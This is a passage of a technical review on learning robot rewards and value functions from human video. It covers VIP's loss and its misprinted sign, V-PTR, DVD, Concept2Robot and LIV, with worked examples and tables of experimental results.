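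The dual determines V only up to a constant. Adding 5 to every value raises the first term by 5(1 − γ) and lowers the second by the same amount. Ma and colleagues settle the constant, and save themselves a separate value network, by defining the value as minus an embedding distance:

V(o; g) = −d(o, g), where d(o, g) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

The distance from the goal to itself is zero. The method is called value-implicit because the value is implicit in the embedding.

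### The loss, and a sign error in print

The embedding adds another layer to the problem. Ma and colleagues want the φ with which the imagined person could do best, so φ has to maximise the same expression that V minimises. They assume that V has already reached its optimum and that this optimum equals −d, which leaves only the maximisation over φ. Flipping the sign turns it into a loss to minimise. They then replace one term with an upper bound that was numerically steadier, and the result is

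L = (1 − γ) E[d(o₀, g)] + log E[exp(1 + γd(o′, g) − d(o, g))]

The first term pulls the opening frame of a clip towards its last frame, the goal. The second uses two consecutive frames from between them, and it falls when the earlier one moves away from the goal or the later one moves closer. The exponential gives most weight to the pairs furthest from this pattern.

If each frame has to be about one unit further from the goal than the frame after it, frame 10 has to be much further from the goal than frame 40, even though the loss never compares the two directly. Ma and colleagues call this implicit time-contrastive learning, because the loss of Sermanet and colleagues pushes distant frames apart explicitly.

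Equation 6 in the paper swaps the two distances, putting 1 + d(o, g) − γd(o′, g) in the exponent. This must be a mistake, because substituting −d for V in Equation 4 gives the order shown above. The PyTorch pseudocode in the paper's appendix also uses that order, as does the loss reprinted in *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with the same lead author. The same mistake appears in a workshop version by Ma and colleagues.

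It is easy to check what difference the order makes. Take a clip that starts 50 frames before its goal, and work out both losses for three sets of distances:

| Distances to the goal | Loss with the pseudocode's signs | Loss with the printed signs |
|---|---|---|
| All zero | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ideal, from 31.8 down to 0 | 0.64 | 2.64 |
| Twice the ideal | 0.27 | 4.27 |

With the printed signs, giving every image the same embedding would minimize the loss, which would make the reward useless. The pseudocode uses different signs, so spreading out the frames' embeddings lowers the loss.

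Ma and colleagues trained on the same part of Ego4D as R3M, about 72,000 clips of 10 to 150 frames each, but without the captions that R3M uses. They cut a random stretch out of each clip and treated its last frame as the goal, so almost any frame can serve as a goal, including one from the middle of a movement. They also added pairs of frames from other videos to the second term, which pushes unrelated images away from the goal.

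### Does the loss really learn a value?

The bottom row of the table shows that doubling the ideal distances lowers the loss further, so the ideal distances don't minimise it. If every distance is A times the ideal, every exponent becomes 1 − A and the loss is 1 − 0.36A, which keeps falling as A grows. In practice, a small weight penalty and a limited number of training steps presumably keep the scale from growing too far. The scale doesn't affect a planner that only compares distances, but it does mean that a distance of 10 can't be read as ten discounted steps.

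The cause is the shortcut of defining V through φ. The dual problem minimises over V and maximises over φ. Once V is a function of φ, only the maximisation is left, and it pulls the values in the wrong direction. *Value Implicit Pretraining does not learn representations suitable for Reinforcement Learning*, by Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, makes this objection in general terms, saying that VIP pushes up a function of the one-step error that value learning should push down. Amy Zhang co-wrote both this paper and the VIP paper.

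Their counterexample has two states and two actions, one that stays in the current state and one that switches to the other. The correct value is 0 at the goal and −1 away from it. An embedding distance can represent these values exactly, but VIP converged on wrong ones. They also trained VIP on recordings of four simulated walking and running robots. With the value defined as a distance, the embeddings collapsed on most of the tasks, and the values along a good run did not follow the expected pattern.

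Sikchi and colleagues also criticise the proof's assumption that no two images share an embedding. A reward function should often give two images the same embedding, for example when they differ only by a cloud passing the window. They also object that VIP ignores the constraint that shares of time can't be negative. That objection doesn't seem to apply to the published method because, as Nachum and Dai explain, the logarithm-and-exponential form already enforces this constraint.

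None of these tests used Ego4D or the released VIP model, so they don't show that VIP's rewards are bad. Sikchi and colleagues suspect that VIP works because its training videos show competent people and because the loss contrasts neighbouring frames. If they are right, VIP is closely related to the methods that learn from frame order, though its justification is more elaborate.

Ma and colleagues trained the same network on the same video with a standard value-learning loss, the square of the one-step error r + γV(o′) − V(o). As a reward, this version beat all the earlier representations from easy starting positions but was far less effective than VIP from hard ones. The standard loss has no term that pulls the first frame towards the last, which Ma and colleagues think explains the gap. This result also suggests that the useful part of VIP may be the pull between distant frames, whether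 or not the distances are correct values.

### From distances to rewards

After training, the network stays fixed. The reward for a step is the reduction in distance to the goal image:

R(o, o′) = d(o, g) − d(o′, g)

A step that cuts the distance from 10 to 8 gets a reward of 2. Without a discount, the intermediate distances cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, and the rewards over T steps add up to d₀ − d_T. An attempt that starts at 10 and ends at 1 gets 9, whether the robot went straight there or wandered. For a given start, the total depends only on how close the last image looks to the goal, so a robot that ends at a misleadingly similar image gets nearly the full reward.

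Intermediate distances matter because a robot that plans only a short way ahead gets stuck if it has to pass through images that look further from the goal. Ma and colleagues counted how often the distance to the goal increased from one step to the next in successful demonstrations by their own robot arm. With VIP, it increased on 24% of steps, the lowest rate of the five networks they compared, versus 32% with R3M and 44% with CLIP. VIP still gave those steps a negative reward, although they were part of successful demonstrations.

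### Twelve tasks in a simulated kitchen

Ma and colleagues ran their main tests in FrankaKitchen, a simulation in which a robot arm moves ordinary kitchen objects into set positions. They used 12 tasks, each with three camera views and three random seeds, for a total of 108 runs per method and setting. The goal for each task was a single image, the last frame of a demonstration. In the easy setting, the gripper started near the object and had 50 steps. In the hard setting, it started above the edge of the stove for every task and had 100 steps.

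The first test used each network's reward for planning. At every step, the planner proposed 32 sequences of 12 actions, simulated each one, and scored it by the embedding distance at the end. VIP solved about 30% of the tasks and was the only network to make substantial progress in the hard setting.

They then let the planner try more sequences per step. VIP's success rate rose to 44%, while the strongest of the other networks, R3M and one trained to classify photographs, often did worse than before. A larger search is better at finding high-scoring images, so the decline suggests that these networks' highest-scoring images often didn't show the finished task. VIP's improvement is good evidence that its distance was a better guide, although more than half of its runs still failed.

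Trial-and-error learning gave similar results. When VIP supplied both the reward and the policy's representation of the scene, the overall success rate reached 40% after 500,000 training steps in the easy setting and a million in the hard one. This figure is based on the best result up to each evaluation, so it wouldn't reflect any later decline. When Ma and colleagues kept VIP's embedding but replaced its reward with a sparse success reward, the robot solved none of the tasks. The sparse reward didn't help even when the policy had the true positions of everything.

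Better image features alone can't explain VIP's lead. In a separate test, policies that learned to imitate demonstrations using each network's embedding as input succeeded 53.6% of the time with VIP and 55.9% with R3M, even though R3M was much worse at scoring progress. The training footage doesn't explain the lead either, since two other standard methods of training image networks also produced much poorer rewards than VIP when applied to Ego4D.

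Ma and colleagues also compared VIP's reward with the dense reward hand-written by the simulator's designers. On 8 of the 12 tasks, the two agreed closely from at least one of three camera views, with an R² of up to 0.95. Counting only the best view makes the agreement look stronger. The hand-written reward also includes the position of the arm and a bonus for approaching the object, so a learned reward that mostly tracked the arm would agree with it to some extent. More reassuringly, a separate measurement showed that when the planner followed VIP's reward, the objects themselves generally moved closer to their goal positions, as did the arm.

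### Twenty demonstrations on a real arm

Ma and colleagues used the reward to choose what a real robot arm should learn from existing recordings. They collected 20 demonstrations each of pushing a bottle to a line, putting a toy watermelon on a plate, and folding a towel. For the fourth task, closing a drawer, they used 10 demonstrations and 20 failed attempts.

Plain imitation, also known as behaviour cloning, trains the policy to reproduce every recorded action equally. Reward-weighted regression gives each action a weight that depends on its reward:

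L(π) = −E[exp(τR(o, o′)) · log π(a | φ(o))]

The constant τ controls how strongly the reward affects the weight of each step. With τ at 0.1, the value used for three of the tasks, a step that cuts the distance by 2 has a weight of 1.22, and a step that increases it by 2 has a weight of 0.82. With τ at 1, which worked better for the drawer, the weights are 7.4 and 0.14. The policy still learns only from actions in the recordings, but training gives more weight to those that made progress.

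This formula closely matches the missing half of the derivation, which recovers the policy from V. Nachum and Dai show that once V is known, the best policy comes from weighting each recorded action by exp(r + γV(o′) − V(o)). With V equal to −d, γ close to 1 and the same r at every step, this weighting gives reward-weighted regression with τ = 1. Human video has no actions to weight, so robot demonstrations must supply them.

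Each policy made ten attempts at each task:

| Successes out of 10 | VIP, reward-weighted | VIP, plain imitation | R3M, reward-weighted | R3M, plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 10 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Push bottle | 9 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Melon on plate | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold towel | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Across all four tasks, weighting by VIP's reward raised the number of successes from 13 to 34 out of 40. With only ten attempts per task, the difference between nine successes and five for the bottle could easily be luck, but the difference between nine and two for the towel is much less likely to be. Folding a towel depends on a brief key moment, picking up the edge, and extra weight on the right actions should help most there.

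In the drawer task, two thirds of the recordings were failures, which plain imitation copies as readily as the successes. VIP's reward evidently helped the policy avoid copying the failures. R3M's reward also helped a lot, so this task doesn't require VIP in particular.

Ma and colleagues noticed that the reward-weighted VIP policies sometimes tried again after failing to close the drawer fully or pick up the towel, which they didn't see with R3M. When they trained VIP from scratch on only the few robot recordings, every attempt failed, and the arm's safety system stopped nearly all of them. These failures are the paper's clearest evidence that the human video contributed something the robot data could not.

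R3M's plain-imitation policies did worse here than in the experiments by Nair and colleagues, who chose a different camera angle for each task. Ma and colleagues used one angle for all four tasks, and they say the numbers from the two papers aren't comparable.

### How general is the reward?

Ma and colleagues present VIP as a step towards a universal reward. Their strongest evidence is that a single frozen network, trained only on human video, gave useful rewards for 16 robot tasks. However, all 16 took place in one simulated kitchen and at one real table. The robot and scenes were certainly new to the network, but its training video probably included some of the tasks, such as closing a drawer.

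Each task also needed a goal image showing it completed. In the simulator, this was the last frame of a demonstration. In the easy setting, the robot's starting position came from an earlier frame of the same demonstration. On the real arm, the goal was the average embedding of the last frames of all the demonstrations. So someone had already completed every task, in the same scene and from the same camera angle, before VIP could score it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only goal images from the robot's own setting. They also note that one image can't specify a task in which the intermediate steps matter, such as rinsing a cup before putting it back where it was.

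The planning results depend on exact knowledge of what each action sequence would lead to, which no real robot has. To choose each action, the planner tried 32 sequences in the simulator itself, for a total of about 19,000 simulated steps over a 50-step task. A real robot would have to predict the outcomes with a learned model, whose errors would add to any errors in the reward.

The real-robot tests avoid this problem, but they are much less demanding of the reward. The arm never practised with VIP's reward, which was used only to reweight recordings that people had made for the same task. A wrong score for an unfamiliar image did no harm unless that image appeared in the recordings. A robot learning by trial and error would encounter many unfamiliar images.

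An embedding distance is symmetric, which is a problem for steps that can't be undone. Video of people cooking pushes the network to place a whole egg and a cracked egg fairly close together, since one soon follows the other. Suppose the goal image shows a whole egg in its carton, and the robot drops the egg. The distance to the goal increases only a little, so the robot gets a small penalty, as if a few good steps could make up for the accident, even though a broken egg can't be made whole again. Ma and colleagues say they didn't notice any harm from this symmetry in their tests, but they suggest replacing the distance with a quasimetric, a kind of distance that can be different in each direction.

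## Can human video supply a starting value function instead of a reward?

A VIP reward stays fixed after training on human video, so any mistakes it makes about the robot's kitchen go uncorrected. Alternatively, the video can be used only to learn an initial value function, which is then corrected using robot data with real rewards. In theory, the two options are closely related because of Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial values. In practice, researchers who choose the second option usually keep the image encoder and learn most of the rest of the value function from robot data.

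*Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions* (Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine, 2023) introduced the method for learning from video. *Robotic Offline RL from Internet Videos via Value-Function Pre-Training* (Bhateja, Guo and colleagues, 2023) then applied it to human video and a real robot arm, in a system called V-PTR (Video Pre-Training for Robots).

### Two goals in one kitchen

An intent-conditioned value function has three inputs: the current state s, an outcome g that might occur, and an intention z, which is the goal the person is pursuing. Its value is

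V(s, g, z) = E[Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = g)]

for someone who starts at s and acts as well as possible to reach z. The term 1(sₜ = g) is 1 if the state at step t is g and 0 otherwise. V is therefore high if g is likely to turn up soon on the way to z.

Suppose a person stands at a counter, with a spoon in a closed drawer and a mug on a shelf. To get the spoon they grasp the handle, open the drawer and pick up the spoon, which takes three steps. To get the mug they reach for the shelf and pick it up, which takes two. If γ is 0.9 and the episode ends once they have what they want, the values from the counter are:

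| Outcome g | Acting to get the spoon | Acting to get the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | 0.81 | 0 |
| Spoon in hand | 0.73 | 0 |
| Mug in hand | 0 | 0.81 |

### What was the person trying to do?

Training takes two consecutive frames, s and s′, picks an outcome g and an intention z from the frames in the dataset, and moves V(s, g, z) towards the target

1(s = g) + γV(s′, g, z)

This is temporal-difference learning, which corrects the estimate at one moment using the estimate a moment later. For the step from grasping the handle to the open drawer, with the open drawer as the outcome and the spoon as the intention, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

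The target is only right if the step is one that somebody pursuing z would take, and the video has no labels for what people wanted. Ghosh and colleagues get round this with the implied advantage of the step:

A = 1(s = z) + γV(s′, z, z) − V(s, z, z)

Opening the drawer is the best possible step towards the spoon, so its advantage for that intention is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. If the mug is three steps away from the handle and four from the open drawer, the advantage for the mug is 0.9 × 0.656 − 0.729 = −0.14. The loss weights each correction accordingly:

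L = |α − 1(A < 0)| · (target − V(s, g, z))²

With α at 0.9, as in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, the step has a weight of 0.9 for the spoon and only 0.1 for the mug. (Bhateja and colleagues print the weight without the absolute value. That would make the second weight negative and reward the network for its errors, so it is presumably a misprint.)

The advantage relies on the network's own estimates, which are poor early in training. It also relies on the one outcome the video shows, so, like VIP, it can overrate a shove that succeeded by luck. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this optimistic bias but say it caused little trouble in their tests.

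### One list of numbers for every task

The network computes the value as a product of three parts:

V(s, g, z) = φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(g)

In V-PTR, φ(s) and ψ(g) are lists of 256 numbers and T(z) is a 256 × 256 matrix. Because states and outcomes go through different functions, the value of getting from one state to another can differ from the value of going back, as it should for cracking an egg, which can't be undone. VIP's distance is the same in both directions.

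The main reason for the factorised form is what it does for later tasks. Let R(g) be any reward for being in state g. The value of pursuing z is then

Σ R(g) V(s, g, z) = φ(s)ᵀ [T(z) Σ R(g) ψ(g)]

where the sums run over all outcomes g. If the spoon is worth 1 and an open drawer costs 0.5, the value of going for the spoon from the counter is 0.73 − 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.32. The bracket doesn't depend on s, so the value function for any reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in φ(s). A learner that already has a good φ only needs to find the weights.

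Ghosh and colleagues prove that this holds approximately when the factorised function is approximately right. The proof assumes that the later task takes place in the same environment as the video, but a robot's kitchen differs from the environments in Ego4D. Their evidence for transfer between bodies comes from a two-dimensional simulation in which agents of different shapes push blocks. When the video showed only agents of other shapes, theirs was the only method compared whose features led to good performance. A network without the factorised form fitted the value function more closely, but its features were less useful afterwards.

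### V-PTR's three phases

In the first phase, Bhateja and colleagues trained an intent-conditioned value function on about four million pairs of consecutive frames from the same Ego4D clips that R3M and VIP used. The outcome was the next frame, a later frame or a frame from another video. They kept the image network from this phase and dropped T and ψ.

The second phase used 150,000 steps from the Bridge dataset, in which people steer a small WidowX arm through tasks in toy kitchens. These recordings include actions, so the robot can learn a Q-function, Q(s, a), which gives the value of taking action a in state s. Conservative Q-learning trains it by minimising

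(Q(s, a) − r − γQ(s′, a′))² + c · [log Σ exp Q(s, ·) − Q(s, a)]

The first part is the usual temporal-difference error. The second part lowers the Q-values of all actions, especially the highest ones, and raises the Q-value of the recorded action a. This counteracts offline learning's tendency to overestimate Q-values, and the constant c sets the strength of the correction. A policy learns at the same time to choose actions with high Q-values. The policy and the Q-network also receive a label for the task.

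In the third phase, training continued with demonstrations of the target task, which made up a tenth of each batch. The target kitchen did not appear in the Bridge data used for the second phase. The main text gives 10 demonstrations per task, but according to the appendix, the main pick-and-place results used 44 and a separate test used 10.

### Half the attempts, instead of one in ten

Bhateja and colleagues ran 12 attempts per task, varying the gripper and object positions, then repeated the four pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects added as distractors. In the table, "VIP start" means starting with VIP's image network and then applying the same robot training. "No video" leaves out the first phase, and "no Bridge" leaves out the second.

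| Successes out of 12 | V-PTR | VIP start | R3M, imitation | No video | No Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croissant out of bowl | 7 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| – with distractors | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Sweet potato on plate | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| – with distractors | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Knife in pot | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| – with distractors | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cucumber in pot | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
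| – with distractors | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New objects out of bowl (of 9) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Open microwave | 5 | 2 | – | 0 | – |
| Sweep beans | 6 | 5 | – | 2 | – |

Without distractors, V-PTR succeeded in 24 of 48 pick-and-place attempts, compared with 5 for the version without video and 7 for the version without Bridge. Neither source helped much alone, and what V-PTR learned from video seems to have helped only once a large robot dataset had adapted it to the arm. V-PTR showed no such advantage with new target objects. Bhateja and colleagues report a 50% success rate there, but their table shows 3 out of 9, the same as for the version that started from VIP.

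Video helped less in another comparison. When Bhateja and colleagues described the tasks in words instead of numbering them, V-PTR succeeded in 44 of 72 attempts and the version without video in 21. With only 10 demonstrations per task, the totals were 25 and 9, though the version without video was better at sweeping beans, with 5 successes to 2. Both versions opened the microwave more often in this test than in the main one, which suggests that luck strongly affects the results of 12 attempts.

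The comparisons with R3M and VIP are harder to interpret. R3M's image network uses batch normalisation, which makes conservative Q-learning unstable, so Bhateja and colleagues trained it by imitation instead. VIP's network has the same problem, which V-PTR avoids by using a different kind of normalisation. Part of V-PTR's lead over VIP may therefore come from the architecture rather than from what the networks learned from Ego4D. The comparison with the version without video doesn't have this difficulty, because that version differs from V-PTR only in its starting weights.

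### Old values, useful features

Two studies from 2026, both using simulated robots and no human video, help explain why it makes sense to keep the image network and discard the values. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) gave a robot a policy learned from demonstrations and let it practise with either a pre-trained or a random Q-function. Over six tasks, pre-training helped little and sometimes did harm. A Q-function learned from demonstrations predicts the reward for continuing to follow the existing policy, but practice changes the policy. The mismatch remained even when the starting policy succeeded almost every time.

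A follow-up, *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hung, Dong and colleagues, 2026), kept only the image network and the first layer of the Q-function. Average success on 18 tasks rose from 81.0% to 91.7%, and the robots needed about half as much practice. In successful demonstrations, the arm's joint readings alone reveal how far the task has progressed, so the network could predict value without using the image much. To prevent this, the team added a loss that trains the network to rank good actions above bad ones, which requires locating the objects. V-PTR's first phase can't have exactly this problem because human video has no joint readings, but the position of the person's hand in the image could reveal progress in the same way.

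### Learning from the robot's failures

*Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct successor to V-PTR that uses human video. It trains three models on about a million samples of human video: a policy, a dynamics model that predicts what an action will lead to, and a value model. For a successful video, the value target is γ raised to the number of frames left, so it again depends on counting frames. The method then corrects the dynamics and value models using about 400 robot attempts, collected in three hours, of which 27% failed.

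When the robot fails a task, the policy proposes other actions it could have taken, the dynamics model predicts their results, and the value model picks the best action. The policy then trains on that action. Two rounds of this process, starting from 25 demonstrations per task, raised successes on five real tasks from 31 to 64 out of 75 attempts. Without human video, there were 39 successes after the final round.

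That comparison removes human video from all three models at once. A narrower comparison started with all three models trained on DROID, the robot dataset, and recorded 46 successes. Replacing only the dynamics and value models with versions trained on human video gave 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Replacing the policy as well gave 64. So the evidence that human video improves the policy is stronger than the evidence that it improves the value model.

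Chen and colleagues also tested whether the proposals that the value model ranked higher led to more recoveries. They put the robot back into 30 failed states and had it carry out the highest-ranked, middle and lowest-ranked proposals, which led to 19, 10 and 1 recoveries respectively. This is good evidence that the dynamics and value models together rank proposals well after being corrected with robot data. The models were less reliable at detecting irreversible failures. In those failures, 18% of the frames after the mistake still passed every check and went into training with a supposed correction.

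*ROVE* (2026), from the robot maker XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes a humanoid whose value function learns from both robot recordings and human video. The value function scores states, not actions, so it can use both sources even though human hands and robots move differently. Over three rounds of practice with human help, success at erasing a whiteboard rose from 45% to 80%. The human video included recoveries from near-failures, and a value function trained without it overrated a half-erased board. However, the paper shows this only with value curves for one recording and doesn't compare success rates with and without human video.

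### Somebody still has to give the reward

V-PTR does not provide a reward for a new task. If the new task is hanging up a towel, the image network may recognise towels and hooks, but it doesn't score how well the robot is doing. Someone has to demonstrate the task and label the rewards, which V-PTR sets to 1 on the last three steps of each demonstration. This is easy as long as every recording is a success. Once the robot makes its own attempts, someone has to judge them, and people still did this in both *Learning from Failure* and *ROVE*.

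The intent-conditioned value function itself could supply a score, since V(s, g, g) measures how soon a person heading for g would get there from s. In *ViVa*, Dashora, Ghosh and Levine (2025) tested this in simulation. They trained the function on Ego4D and then on footage from the robot's simulator, and added its output to a sparse success reward while the robot practised. They wanted the value and not the features, so they dropped the factorised form, which had given worse values.

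Ego4D alone produced a poor reward. With a small amount of simulator footage, starting from Ego4D roughly doubled performance at moving an object into a tray, but the benefit shrank as the footage increased. In a simulated kitchen, footage of about 1,000 failed attempts at opening a cabinet was enough, and starting from Ego4D tended to speed up learning there too.

Dashora and colleagues added the value itself to the reward at every step because potential-based shaping, which adds the change in value between steps, gave noisier results. Their method therefore lacks potential-based shaping's guarantee that the best policy stays the same. They also warn that errors in the value can lead the robot to states that only appear to be near the goal.

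## How is the reward told which new task is wanted?

V-PTR needs labelled demonstrations of each new task, and Value-Implicit Pre-training needs a goal image from the robot's own scene. Both are awkward to provide for a task the robot has never done. Someone who wants a towel hung up would rather show the robot a video of a person doing it, or ask for it in words.

### Two cups and three descriptions

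Suppose two cups stand 10 centimetres apart and the task is to move them further apart. A person could describe the task with a goal image of the cups 30 centimetres apart, a video of somebody sliding them outwards, or the sentence "move the two cups apart".

The goal image doesn't show where the cups started. If the robot's cups start 40 centimetres apart, a reward for making the scene more like the image will favour pushing them together. The image also contains a tablecloth and a shadow, and nothing in it marks them as irrelevant.

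The video shows the cups moving apart, but it also shows other details that may or may not be part of the task. The person might have used both hands, moved the left cup first and stopped at exactly 30 centimetres. *Masked IRL* (2025), a paper on learning rewards from users' demonstrations and instructions, has a similar example. One demonstration could mean that the robot should stay close to the person, avoid a laptop, do both, or just move along curved paths.

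The sentence makes clear that the distance between the cups matters and the tablecloth doesn't. It doesn't specify which cups to move if there are three, or how far to move them.

| Description | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Goal image | Where the cups should end up | Whether they had to move apart; whether the background matters |
| Human video | The start, the motion and the end | Which parts of the motion matter |
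| Sentence | The kind of change | Which cups, how far, and how to move them |

Researchers disagree about the best way to specify the task. Most progress rewards use language, according to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, who warn that language can leave out physical details, especially in long tasks. In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) prefer language because a sentence can be as vague or precise as the user likes and can combine familiar actions and objects in new ways. *Zero-WAM* (2026) argues for human video instead because it shows how the task should unfold.

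There is some evidence that pictures help. *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, could estimate from a single image how much of a task a robot had completed. The models received either key frames from a demonstration or a list of written steps. GPT-5's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true order when it received key frames, against 0.56 with text. But the key frames showed a robot doing the task, not a person, and many models did much worse when the demonstration came from a different camera angle. The correlation for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, one of the larger models, fell from 0.84 to 0.51.

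A clear description also doesn't help if the reward's input doesn't show whether the task was done. A single image, for example, doesn't show whether the cups moved apart. Chen, Nair and Finn, who raised this problem, therefore score a stretch of video instead. A simpler fix is to supply the opening image along with the current one, as in LOReL, an earlier language-based reward that Ma and colleagues use for comparison.

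### A fixed list of actions

The simplest way to turn labelled human video into a reward is to train a classifier on it. *Concept2Robot* (Shao, Migimatsu and colleagues, 2020) uses a classifier trained to sort Something-Something clips into 174 kinds of action, such as closing something or pushing something from left to right. The classifier scores a video of the robot's attempt for each action, and the score for the wanted action is the reward.

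Shao and colleagues used this reward to train a separate policy for each task in simulation, then trained a single policy to imitate them all. The combined policy takes a sentence and an image of the starting scene as input. It learned a large share of its 78 training tasks, and in some examples it handled new but similar instructions.

Only the policy has that flexibility, because the reward doesn't take a sentence as input. The classifier has no output for hanging up a towel, so it can't score attempts at that task. Somebody would have to collect and label clips of people hanging up towels, add a 175th action to the list and retrain the classifier.

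The labels in the list also use "something" in place of object names. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adapt2Reward*, suspect that this is why the classifier was a poor reward for tasks such as dropping a box onto a book. They also point out the more basic problem that a model can learn to tell closing a drawer from opening one without learning to detect that the drawer is still slightly open. Half-closing a drawer still looks more like closing than like any of the other 173 actions.

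### Are these two videos of the same task?

Chen and colleagues got rid of the list of tasks by training their network, the Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator (DVD), to estimate the probability that two videos show the same task. To set a new task, a person supplies one video of somebody doing it, and the reward is the probability that the robot's video shows the same task.

The network has two parts:

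R(d, d′) = f_sim( f_enc(d), f_enc(d′) )

The encoder f_enc turns each video into a list of numbers. It was trained earlier on Something-Something and stays fixed. Only f_sim, a small network that compares the two lists, learns from the new data.

Each training example contains three videos: d_i and d_i′, which have the same task label, and d_j, which has a different one. The loss is the usual cross-entropy for a yes-or-no question:

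L = −E[ log R(d_i, d_i′) + log(1 − R(d_i, d_j)) ]

If the network gives the matching pair a probability of 0.9 and the other pair 0.2, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. Answering 0.5 both times gives 1.39. (The paper omits the minus sign but says to minimise the expression, which would teach the network the opposite.)

About half of the sampled videos show a robot. For tasks with both human and robot footage, a matching pair can be a hand closing a cupboard and a gripper closing a drawer, and the network has to find what they have in common. For the other tasks, it only compares human videos with each other. Each training clip is a random stretch of 20 to 40 frames and keeps the same label even if it leaves out the moment of completion. So DVD, too, learns to recognise the kind of action more than whether it succeeded.

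Chen and colleagues used the reward for planning. In simulation, the robot repeated these steps three times per attempt:

1. The planner draws 100 random sequences of 20 actions.
2. A video-prediction model generates the frames that each sequence would probably produce.
3. DVD compares each predicted video with the person's video.
4. The robot carries out one of the five highest-scoring sequences, picked at random.

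This is more realistic than the planning tests of Value-Implicit Pre-training, which used the simulator itself to look ahead. But it takes a lot of robot data. The real arm needed about 75 hours to collect enough to train the video-prediction model, although it could do this unattended.

### More human video, up to a point

For the test on unseen tasks, Chen and colleagues trained DVD on robot videos of opening a drawer, moving something from right to left, and leaving objects where they were, with 120 videos of each. They added human videos showing three to twelve kinds of action, none of which matched the test tasks. The table gives the success rates in percent, from 300 attempts per task.

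| | Close drawer | Turn tap right | Push cup away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 20 | 9 | 32 | 20 |
| Robot video only, human video as goal | 67 | 1 | 30 | 33 |
| Robot video only, robot video as goal | 29 | 24 | 28 | 27 |
| With 3 human actions | 66 | 19 | 40 | 42 |
| With 6 human actions | 59 | 17 | 56 | 44 |
| With 9 human actions | 58 | 53 | 55 | 55 |
| With 12 human actions | 32 | 49 | 57 | 46 |

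When the reward was trained without human video, the robot often closed the drawer but almost never turned the tap. Chen and colleagues think the robot moved to the same area whatever the goal video showed, which happened to work for the drawer. When the training data included human videos of nine actions, the robot succeeded more than half the time on each of the three tasks, so the reward must have been responding to the goal video.

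However, the tasks were easy, since a small push on the right object in the right direction was enough. The drawer started 0.07 open in the simulator's units and counted as closed below 0.05, and the tap had to turn by only 0.01. These results are good evidence that DVD can identify from a human video which object to push and in which direction, but weak evidence that it can detect when a task is finished.

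Going from nine human actions to twelve lowered the average by nine points, and nearly all of the drop came from the drawer task. It isn't clear why. Chen and colleagues chose the later actions arbitrarily, and some may have been unhelpful. They also seem to have repeated the attempts but not the training, in which case one unlucky training run could explain the drop.

The real-robot test showed a similar pattern. DVD learned from robot videos of closing things and of pushing things from left to right, filmed beside a file cabinet. The test scene had a toy kitchen, and the unseen task was to push a tissue box from right to left. When DVD also learned from human videos of six actions, the robot succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts. With robot videos only, it succeeded in 6 when the goal video showed a human and 8 when it showed a robot. Random actions succeeded in 5. With so few attempts, the gap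 between 14 and 8 could be luck. Successes fell to 11 when the human videos covered nine actions and to 9 when they covered twelve.

DVD's main advantage is that a new task requires only one human video, which need not come from the robot's scene. But training requires a task label on every human video, as well as some robot demonstrations. In the tests on new scenes, cutting the robot demonstrations from 120 to 20 per task made only a small difference.

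### A sentence as the goal

*LIV* (Language-Image Value learning) extends Value-Implicit Pre-training to sentences. Ma and colleagues started from CLIP, which has an image network φ and a text network ψ. Both networks output vectors in the same space, so the distance between an image and a sentence can be measured just as it can between two images.

The training loss has two terms:

L = L_VIP − E[ log ( e^cos(φ(g), ψ(l)) / mean of e^cos(φ(g′), ψ(l)) ) ]

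Here l is a clip's caption, g is its last frame, and the mean runs over the last frames g′ of all the clips in the batch. The cosine measures similarity, from −1 to 1. The first term, L_VIP, is the Value-Implicit Pre-training loss, which arranges a clip's frames by how soon they lead to the last one. The second term pulls the caption "close the drawer" towards the picture of the shut drawer and away from the final frames of other clips. Together, the two terms should make the frames increasingly similar to the caption as the task progresses, even though the second term uses only the last frame of each clip.

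CLIP trains with the second term alone, and Ma and colleagues show that it is a special case of the first. Use a sentence as the goal in the Value-Implicit Pre-training loss, and define the value as the cosine divided by 1 − γ. Then take clips that consist of nothing but their last frame, repeated. Every frame and its successor are now the same, so the loss becomes

−cos(g, l) + log E[ exp(1 + cos(g′, l)) ]

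which is the second term plus 1. CLIP's training is what remains of value learning when nothing in the video moves. In practice, Ma and colleagues also included the full loss with sentences as goals when training on human video, because the resulting models were better.

LIV learned from captioned EPIC-KITCHENS clips and no robot data. On some robot videos, the distance between the current frame and the sentence describing the task fell as the task progressed. In one video, it rose briefly when the robot lifted a hat higher than necessary before putting it on a bottle. The distance curves were bumpier for sentences than for goal images.

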